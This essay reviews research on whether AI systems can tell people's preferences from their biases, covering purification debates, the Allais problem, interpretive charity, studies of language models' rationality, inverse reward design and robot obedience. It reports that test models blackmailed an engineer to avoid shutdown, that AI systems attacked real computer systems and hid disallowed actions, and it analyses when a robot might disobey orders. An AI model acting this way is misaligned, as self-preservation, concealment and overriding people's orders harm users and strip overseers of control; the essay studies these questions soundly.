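Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the shell distorts the inner agent's consistent preferences before they affect behaviour. The formula p(R) = π has the same structure, with R as the agent's preferences and p including the shell. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour is compatible with any R. Infante and colleagues' objection is more basic, because it implies there may be no true R to find.

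They don't claim that economists literally believe in an inner agent. They object that economists assume people could reason their way to consistent preferences, without giving any psychological account of how. Psychologists can explain why a prominent display makes someone choose cake. The display draws attention to the cake's attractions, which then count for more in the person's choice. Calling some other distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation.

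Infante and colleagues question whether the inner agent could be slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that such thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to assist it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

They illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no reasoning error by following his inclination to take whichever is displayed more prominently. He could instead force himself to adopt a fixed preference, but the choice would be arbitrary, and it would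 be implausible to say that Joe had that preference all along.

Bernheim and Rangel avoid part of this objection because they define welfare by choices. But they still need some standard of unimpaired choice to decide which choices to discard.

The objection also applies to learners with a built-in model of bias. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about medical risks. They suggest estimating how the patient distorts probabilities, removing the distortion, and acting on the corrected preferences. Infante and colleagues reply that people who have just read that a risk is 1% don't believe it is some other number. They only choose as if they did, so it is unclear what error the doctor has corrected. Infante and colleagues would accept the calculation as "regularisation",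 which means simplifying data to fit a model, as when a statistician assigns one address to someone with two homes. On their view, the doctor could use the result but couldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### Hausman's reply

Hausman replied that one can identify some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is evidence that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and therefore that he prefers fruit. He also denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, but he thinks purified preferences can still be useful evidence of what is good for someone.

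In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which situation reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

Hausman's argument works best for someone who consistently regrets the same kind of choice. Many smokers who want to quit are probably like this, and a learner could check by asking them at different times. Infante and colleagues have shown that Joe might not be like this, but they haven't shown that most people aren't.

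*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends purification using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defense doesn't assume a perfect reasoning process inside the person. But a standard of consistency can show only that the two mug prices conflict, not which one to change.

### When people disagree about the mistake

Perhaps people could settle such conflicts by thinking them over. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais tested this on Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. Savage later described Allais's gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets.

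| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did at first. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Let u be the person's utility for each prize in millions of dollars, with u(0) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means

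u(0.5) > 0.10 · u(2.5) + 0.89 · u(0.5), so 0.11 · u(0.5) > 0.10 · u(2.5)

while preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the reverse, 0.10 · u(2.5) > 0.11 · u(0.5).

Savage's theory included the sure-thing principle, which implies that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever gamble they choose. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12–100 pay the same, so he considered only tickets 1–11. He decided that he wouldn't give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

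Dietrich, Staras and Sugden argue that Savage first reacted intuitively again, this time to the new description, and only then applied the principle. If the new description had led him to favour the risky option, the same principle would have required him to change his other answer.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people a version of these choices, showed each of them an argument against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but a later repeat with 147 people and real money had a similar result. Of the 60 people who initially violated the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to the pattern Allais defended after reading his. The total number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61.

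Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for Savage. In their experiment, 83% of people wanted their choices to follow the principle, but three-quarters of them then broke it. When those who broke it saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% abandoned the principle. This suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, although about half kept both their choices and the principle.

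Hausman considers the Allais problem a misleading test, because some theories of rational choice defend Savage's original preferences. Other errors are less disputed. Still, if a learner had taken people's considered judgements as the truth, its conclusions about some of these people would have depended on which argument they had read. People's explanations of their choices may not help much either, since Wu's participants often defended answers they hadn't chosen.

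### Charity as a normative assumption

Philosophers have proposed general rules for interpreting another mind. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. The interpreter needs each to work out the other, much as a learner needs the planner to infer the reward function. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. If a stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter assumes that the stranger has noticed the rain and is talking about it. Davidson thought this assumption was unavoidable, because without it the interpreter would have no reason to think the stranger had beliefs.

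David Lewis's own "Radical Interpretation" (1974) gives the interpreter more information: every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Under Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter attributes to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that we think someone with his history ought to have. Another principle requires these beliefs and desires to make Karl's behaviour rational.

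Both philosophers' rules are normative assumptions, because watching someone can't show that they are mostly reasonable. The rules exclude the anti-greedy and negated readings of the woman's snacking, in which she reliably defeats her own aims, and the indifferent reading, in which she wants nothing, but they leave two sensible readings. The rule that makes her behaviour as rational as possible favours the view that she wants fruit in the morning and cake in the afternoon. The rule that gives her the desires she ought to have may favour the view that she wants fruit and gives in to temptation, at least if the interpreter values health, though one who values spontaneity might disagree.

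Lewis believed, but didn't prove, that the right constraints would leave only one interpretation, apart from minor details. If two very different interpretations fitted perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. Davidson accepted that several interpretations could fit equally well and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. But switching temperature scales doesn't change what anyone should do, whereas the two interpretations of the woman lead to different snack recommendations.

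In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a modern form of charity called resource rationality, which treats apparent errors as the result of using limited time and mental effort sensibly. For example, acting out of habit saves the effort of planning. They think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and it does seem to rule out someone who carefully picks the worst option every time. It also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, which would favour the woman's morning order if she spends more time on it.

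Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas, including treating biases as efficient in the environments where people evolved. They thought this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly equate human goals with evolution's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal doesn't have to equate the two, but it still assumes that longer deliberation brings people closer to what they want.

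### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences represent human values poorly. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Someone might choose a film because it is beautiful, funny or short, and a learner that doesn't know the reason will struggle to predict what that person would want in a new situation. On this view, people construct preferences from their values when they need to make a choice.

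Sometimes a person's values don't determine which option they prefer. One of the paper's examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they did consider them equal, an extra $100 a year in the new country should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, so the options must either be equal or have one ranked above the other.

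Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then acts. They conclude that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. For broader uses, they would align an AI with standards that people have agreed on for its role, such as those of a good assistant.

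A defender of preferences could reply that these gaps are evidence only against complete rankings. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves some options unranked, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves discuss reward functions with a separate number for each value. Knowing people's reasons would help a learner generalise, but someone would still have to decide whether the woman gives taste too much weight in the afternoon. Agreed standards for an assistant would settle this only if they specified when to overrule a person's immediate wishes.

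### No fact, a vague fact or a hidden fact

These arguments leave three possibilities for a disputed case such as the woman's choice between fruit and cake. The first is that she has a definite preference that is hard to discover, so if two learners disagreed about it, at least one would be wrong. Labels, psychology or a better view of her brain could then help, and the pessimistic scenario would describe a lack of information that a learner might eventually overcome.

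Her preferences may instead be vague, in the way that the word "tall" is vague. She clearly prefers fruit to a stale doughnut, just as some people are clearly tall, but there may be no exact point at which extra pleasure outweighs a risk to her health. The optimistic scenario could then hold for clear cases. In borderline cases, a single precise answer from a learner would be more precise than her preferences are.

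Or there may be no fact about which snack she prefers until she, or someone interpreting her, decides. Steven Byrnes's suggestion that only onlookers compute preferences would fit this view, which is also the closest to the version of the pessimistic scenario in which preferences, beliefs and biases aren't well defined.

Even if there were no fact about what someone really prefers, that wouldn't make the pessimistic scenario true, because the optimistic scenario only requires a learner to separate preferences from biases roughly as people do. If nearly everyone, including the woman, calls the afternoon cake a lapse, a learner could learn that judgement from examples. But it couldn't learn a stable judgement from Joe, who favours the cake when he is in the cafeteria and the fruit when he is in front of the mirror.

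## Can language models tell preferences from biases?

Language models are a natural test of Armstrong's optimistic scenario because developers train them on much of D′, the wider human record. If a few labels have made that record usable, a model should correctly tell preferences from biases in cases unlike the labelled ones, not just define anchoring, and it should use the distinction when it acts. An assistant might correctly say that the woman in the office regards her afternoon cake as a lapse, and still order the cake because its training rewarded it for giving people what they pick.

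### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to look for bias in the labels that train other models. RLHF normally gives every comparison the same β, or assumed reliability. Horter and colleagues instead had a second language model, the judge, estimate the probability b that a bias had influenced each choice, and then set

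β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

Here θ is the value of b at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with b = 0.2 has a β of almost 1, while one with b = 0.6 has a β of about 0.002, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

The judge assesses the rater's answer as well as the question. In a famous problem, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly has given a useful label, and the method keeps it. When the researchers made β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke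 a bias, the benefit disappeared.

Their smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases. The larger one, CogBias, has about 30,000 questions, and the researchers used 29 of its 30 types of bias. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and the answer the bias would produce. The raters were simulated rather than human, and picked the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained reward models on these choices and used those models to train small language models.

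Before this training, the main model they tested answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after training, including with two other ratios of biased to correct labels.

| Biased labels per correct label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A short calculation shows why the judge made such a difference. If the reward model starts with equal scores for the two answers to a question, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. Three biased labels therefore outweigh one correct label unless the correct one has more than three times the β of each biased one. A fixed β gives all four labels the same weight, so it can't favour the correct one, and the researchers found that fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all failed. The calculation also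 shows that the method fails if every rater has the same bias, because there are then no correct labels to favour and the biased answer wins however small β is.

The BRU results were weaker. With three biased labels per correct one, accuracy was about 10% with a fixed β and 49.2% with the judge. Accuracy with the judge was roughly the same as guessing between two answers and not significantly better than the untrained model's, though the test had only 21 questions.

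### What twenty labels could fix

On CogBias, the judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and for some biases it regularly called the correct answer the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases where this happened and reverse the judge's scores for them. After that, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs.

Such a correction is close to what the optimistic scenario describes. A judge that is wrong 80% of the time already separates biased answers from correct ones fairly well, but swaps the labels. Twenty labelled examples are enough to show this, because such a judge would get more than half of them wrong about 99.7% of the time. This is also like choosing between a reading of someone's behaviour and its negation, which no amount of unlabelled behaviour can settle.

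Reversing the scores can't help when the judge's accuracy is about 50%, because the scores then don't separate the answers. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the method improved the trained model by at most one percentage point over a fixed β. For the 21 where accuracy was above 85%, it improved the model by more than 80 points. A few labels were therefore enough for most of these biases, as in the optimistic scenario, but made almost no difference for the others, as in the pessimistic one.

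A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased answer in 98% of BRU pairs without any correction. The datasets differ, so this isn't a clean comparison with the weaker judge, but the result counts against Armstrong's claim that a more intelligent learner would face the same difficulty, at least for well-known biases.

The correction used more information than 20 examples. It used 20 for each of 29 biases, or 580 in total, and the researchers had to know which bias each question was about. Ordinary preference data isn't sorted this way. The researchers also chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

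The experiment provides less evidence about unfamiliar cases. Psychologists have written about the Linda problem since 1983, so a judge may recognise it without understanding why the common answer is wrong. Horter and colleagues also tested their BRU-trained model on 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, where it scored 44.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model without that training. But BRU also covers anchoring, so the bias was not new to the model, and both scores are below what guessing would give.

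More importantly, all these questions have correct answers. The laws of probability determine the answer to the question about Linda, but no comparable rule determines whether a shopper should pay less because the seller is rude. A judge could score 98% on BRU and still be unable to reliably tell biases from preferences. If the judge mistook the shopper's liking for nuts for a bias, the method would discard her preference without any sign of the error.

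Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer may be paternalistic. They defend the method by limiting it to situations in which long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit is sensible, but it excludes most of the disputed cases. Developers would also have to choose the judge model carefully, since Wu found that some models accept false statements about their own choices.

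### Do models expect people to be too rational?

A judge that looks for bias needs some idea of how people really choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions about human choice in five models available in spring 2024, including GPT-4o.

In one task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would take in 9,831 problems that real participants had already answered. The researchers compared the predictions with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. GPT-4o's answers came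 closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

People can depart from expected value without making a mistake. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk. The result shows that GPT-4o was wrong about how people behave, whether bias or preference caused that behavior.

In the other task, the models worked in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. They read about someone choosing between groups of sweets and had to assess how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, is better evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

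The models are poor at predicting people but good at matching people's judgements of each other. Liu and colleagues explain this with earlier research in psychology, which found that people also interpret one another as more rational than they are. On this account, the models have learned how people interpret one another, including the mistakes people make.

A correlation of 0.97 is encouraging for the optimistic scenario, in which a learner only needs to judge roughly as people do. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants the model to correct their judgments. If a shopper offers £1 for chocolate after hearing a low number, an observer who assumes she is rational will conclude that she doesn't much like chocolate, and a model that shares this assumption won't correct the observer. Models in the sweets task also never had to judge whether a choice was a mistake, so the task tested how they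 infer preferences from sensible choices, not how they separate preferences from biases.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason at length before they answer maximised expected gains by default and showed only weak loss aversion. Bini and Jin (2026), however, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, although advanced models were often rational on tasks about beliefs.

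*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The study varied details that shouldn't change how useful the product is, such as whether the purchase was a small treat or a routine one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Every model shifted in this direction, as people do, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect.

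However, the reasons for the shift seem to differ between models and people. According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested, thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes people care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes.

These three studies tested models' own choices, so they don't settle whether current models still overestimate how rational people are. They offer some evidence, because in Liu and colleagues' tests GPT-4o's own choices followed expected value almost as closely (0.90) as its predictions of other people's choices did. If newer models also base their predictions of people partly on what they would choose themselves, they may now predict choices correctly more often but attribute them to the wrong reasons. An assistant would give its user poor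 advice about what to buy if it predicted that a treat would make her ignore the price when it actually made her care about quality.

### Does understanding people's values solve the problem?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about AI alignment. He aimed the argument at researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long warned that human values are too complex to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish-granting machine throws her out. Soares illustrated the problem with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

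Barnett distinguished the problem of producing an explicit function that evaluates any outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person could from the problem of making an AI care about maximising that function. Barnett claimed that MIRI's researchers had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 had made good progress on the first. Anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. This requires more than understanding values, since an AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

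Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them hard to build into an AI's goals, which is a separate task from training it to predict what people want. Another critic pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program would be short and its answers about as sensible as an ordinary person's, but nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe.

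Defenders of Barnett's argument thought the comparison was unfair. They argued that a stranger on the phone knows little about the situation and thinks more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning. Some also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises much as a person's would.

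The commenter Vojta Kovarik suggested that the important question is whether powerful AIs will care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals, extend people's values correctly to new situations, and keep to those values under much stronger optimisation. On this view, GPT-4's good behaviour is welcome but leaves the question mostly open. Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" and explains why he is still very worried about future ones.

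Barnett seems right that language models have made it much easier to get an explicit judgement about ordinary outcomes. For example, a modern assistant can infer that a person who wants their mother out of a fire wants her alive. This is evidence for the optimistic scenario in clear cases, but it doesn't show how few labels would be enough, because GPT-4's developers also trained it on a lot of human feedback.

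The evidence is weaker where people's judgements are unsettled. Barnett's standard is an ordinary person's judgement, while some critics use what people would want after far more reflection than anyone has done. The two standards agree about the fire but may disagree about Joe, who favours cake in the cafeteria and fruit in front of the mirror. A function that reproduces ordinary judgements would give him both answers.

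### From knowing to acting

A model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences by questioning them directly, then used these estimates to predict how they would play the last round of several games. In every game, every model earned more money than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Their answers suggested a fairly even split, but their choices left their partners with little.

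The most detailed evidence on whether training can close such gaps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, Anthropic had put models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to behave better in three such dilemmas.

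| Training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked best even though they were the least like the test, because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Around 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

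Training on the dilemmas themselves could lead a developer who looked only at the blackmail test to think the problem was solved. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

These results suggest that a model can carry values into new situations if it learns the reasons behind them, which fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point that preferences without reasons generalise badly. But Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap like the one Yudkowsky described, in which models learned what Claude was supposed to value without fully adopting those values. After training on documents about Anthropic's principles, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Adding good examples of conversations didn't remove the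 gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. The agents could make progress because each failure already had a test, but there is no test for mistaking a user's bias for a preference, at least where people disagree about which it is.

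Lindsey's more recent assessment, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also discusses why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now concentrates on present-day safety. The reasons include cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to check why they acted as they did.

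Lindsey's assessment is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training transferred badly. They showed that better methods can transfer further, but mostly on older models and in a limited set of tests. Lindsey was describing how alignment training tends to turn out in practice, and could draw on more capable models and real incidents. Together, they suggest that developers can get a model to act on values it understands, but can't yet count on it to do so in every situation.

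Even the successful training concerned values that Anthropic had written down, such as not blackmailing people. To help someone whose choices are biased, a model also has to work out that person's preferences before acting on them. Researchers could test both steps by giving a model a record of someone's purchases, some of them influenced by irrelevant numbers, and asking which prices reflected what the person wanted. The model would then do the person's shopping. If it called the effect of the numbers a bias but still paid the higher prices, it would have failed to act on its judgement. If it stopped buying chocolate with nuts, it would have mistaken a preference for a bias.

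## What can an AI safely do with partly learned preferences?

An AI may have to act before anyone has settled what a person wants. Suppose an assistant in the woman's office can replace her afternoon cake with fruit. Compared with leaving the cake, the swap is worth +1 to her if she is giving in to temptation and −3 if she really wants cake. The assistant can also ask her, which costs 0.1 because it interrupts her work. If q is the probability that she is giving in to temptation, the expected value of swapping without asking is

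q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) = 4q − 3

Suppose her answer would come too late to change today's snack. Asking then leaves her with the cake and has a value of −0.1, so swapping is better than asking only if 4q − 3 is greater than −0.1, which means q must be above 72.5%. Leaving the cake and saying nothing has a value of 0, so it is better than asking if only that day counts. Asking is worthwhile only if the assistant can use the late answer on other days.

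If she answers truthfully and in time, the assistant will know whether to swap the cake. Asking is then worth q − 0.1, and the assistant should swap without asking only if q is above 96.7%. In general, it should skip the question only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, is less than the loss from asking. The threshold for q is much lower when a mistake does less harm. If the assistant brought fruit but left the cake within reach, the loss from a mistake might be only 0.2, and q would only need to be above 50%.

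*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows more generally that a machine has a reason to seek supervision when it is uncertain about what a person wants. It has no such reason if it is certain but wrong.

Suppose the assistant starts with q at 50%, and the woman often says after eating the cake that she wishes she had chosen fruit. The assistant's model assumes that a tempted person would say this on 80% of days and a cake lover on 40%, independently each day. Each remark doubles the odds that she is tempted, so q reaches 80% after two remarks, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. The assistant stops asking after the fifth. But if she makes the remark every day to please her health-conscious colleagues, it isn't evidence of what she wants. The correct probability is still 50%, and at 50% the swap has an expected value of −1. Asking her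 again wouldn't help if she gave the assistant the same answer she gives her colleagues.

A learner that models all human mistakes as random can become overconfident in the same way, because it tends to treat a repeated mistake as a preference, as Shah told the podcast host Filan (2020).

### Preparing for the worst reading

An AI that doesn't trust its probabilities can judge each action by the worst reward function it can't rule out. This fails if a reward function and its negation both remain possible. If an action is worth v more than doing nothing under one, it is worth v less under the other, so its worst-case value is −|v|. No action can therefore beat doing nothing, and an action can only tie if it makes no difference under either reward function. The assistant could rearrange the trolley if the woman doesn't care about the order of the snacks, but it couldn't replace her cake. No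 other rule avoids the problem, because the earlier bound shows that every policy risks at least half the maximum regret.

Ruling out the negated readings is a normative assumption, and it lets the AI do more. Whether the woman is tempted by cake or really wants it, she prefers fresh fruit to a stale doughnut. The assistant could therefore replace the doughnut with the fruit without knowing which is true.

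### What the two scenarios permit

In the optimistic scenario, an AI can draw conclusions well beyond the cases people have labelled. After seeing labelled examples about snacks and deadlines, it might infer that a man who keeps postponing a dental appointment is afraid of the dentist and doesn't enjoy toothache. It could offer to book the appointment. The AI would still calculate when to ask, using its own estimate of q.

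In the pessimistic scenario, that estimate is trustworthy only near the labelled cases, because large errors can begin just outside them. The AI could repeat kinds of help that people have already approved in similar situations. In other situations, it should ask or leave things alone, even if its estimate of q is 99%. It therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations that doesn't depend on its confidence in its answer.

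One possible check is to train several learners on the same labels and have the AI stop when they disagree. But the learners may all miss the same difference. For example, labels from ordinary afternoons may not apply on the woman's birthday, even though the trolley looks the same.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for situations that a designer didn't foresee. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and drives into it.

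Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the context of the maps she had in mind. The robot assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the behaviour produced by the stated reward would be on the training maps, judged by the true reward. A larger β means that the robot considers Alice a better designer. Since the training maps contained no lava, any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't tell whether lava is good, bad or harmless.

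The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty in mind. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A route of four steps crosses one square of lava, and a route of eight steps avoids it. If lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, the short route has an expected value of 6 and the long one is worth 2. A robot that maximises expected value therefore crosses the lava. But the short route is worth −4 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long one.

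In simulations, the researchers trained the robot on maps without lava and tested it on maps that were 5% lava. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had given it no way to identify lava. The method worked less well when the robot first had to classify each square as grass, dirt or target, partly because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

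Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward matter. If the robot compared every plan with staying where it was, it would tend not to move when very uncertain. In these experiments, it did best when it compared plans with the conditions it had experienced in training.

Because the method is cautious, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. They assume that the designer's errors are independent and leave systematic bias to future work. If Alice had consistently misjudged how much the grass mattered, the robot would have learned her mistake.

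### When should a robot disobey?

Obedience seems safer for an AI that only partly understands what someone wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied its drawbacks in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants. It can then follow the latest order or do something else.

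If its model is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better unless the person's orders are perfect, because a robot that always obeys can't correct anyone's mistakes. As the best robot learns, it gets closer to following an order only if the order is the best one.

Some errors in the model are harmless. Suppose a robot chooses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, with no prior expectation about those preferences. If it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, it will still act the same way, because the misjudgment only rescales its estimated rewards. It will also follow the first order if any robot that infers preferences in this model would.

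Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more dangerous than including an irrelevant one. Suppose a robot knows only the price and sweetness of each snack, and the woman orders an expensive fruit salad for the vitamins. Price and sweetness can't explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. Hadfield-Menell adds in his dissertation that a robot with an incomplete model can keep making mistakes however many orders it receives.

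The researchers also propose a way to check whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records whether it would have obeyed each one had that order been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't harm the others.

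The check doesn't reveal systematic bias, because the model assumes that people's mistakes are random. If the woman orders cake every afternoon because it tempts her, her orders are perfectly consistent with her loving cake. An obedient robot would bring the cake. A robot that had inferred her preferences would too, but it might also start bringing cake on days when she hadn't ordered any.

### Pessimistic optimisation

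A similar problem arises when RLHF leads a language model to produce answers unlike any that people have compared. The reward model may score these answers highly by accident, and training then favours them. One response is pessimistic optimisation, which means choosing actions according to a low estimate of their value. Despite its name, this decision rule doesn't assume the pessimistic scenario.

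Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply this to comparisons between answers. Let F(σ, σ′) be the probability that people prefer an answer from policy σ to one from a rival policy σ′. The researchers consider every F that fits the human comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, and look for the policy that achieves

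max over σ of [min over σ′ and F of F(σ, σ′)]

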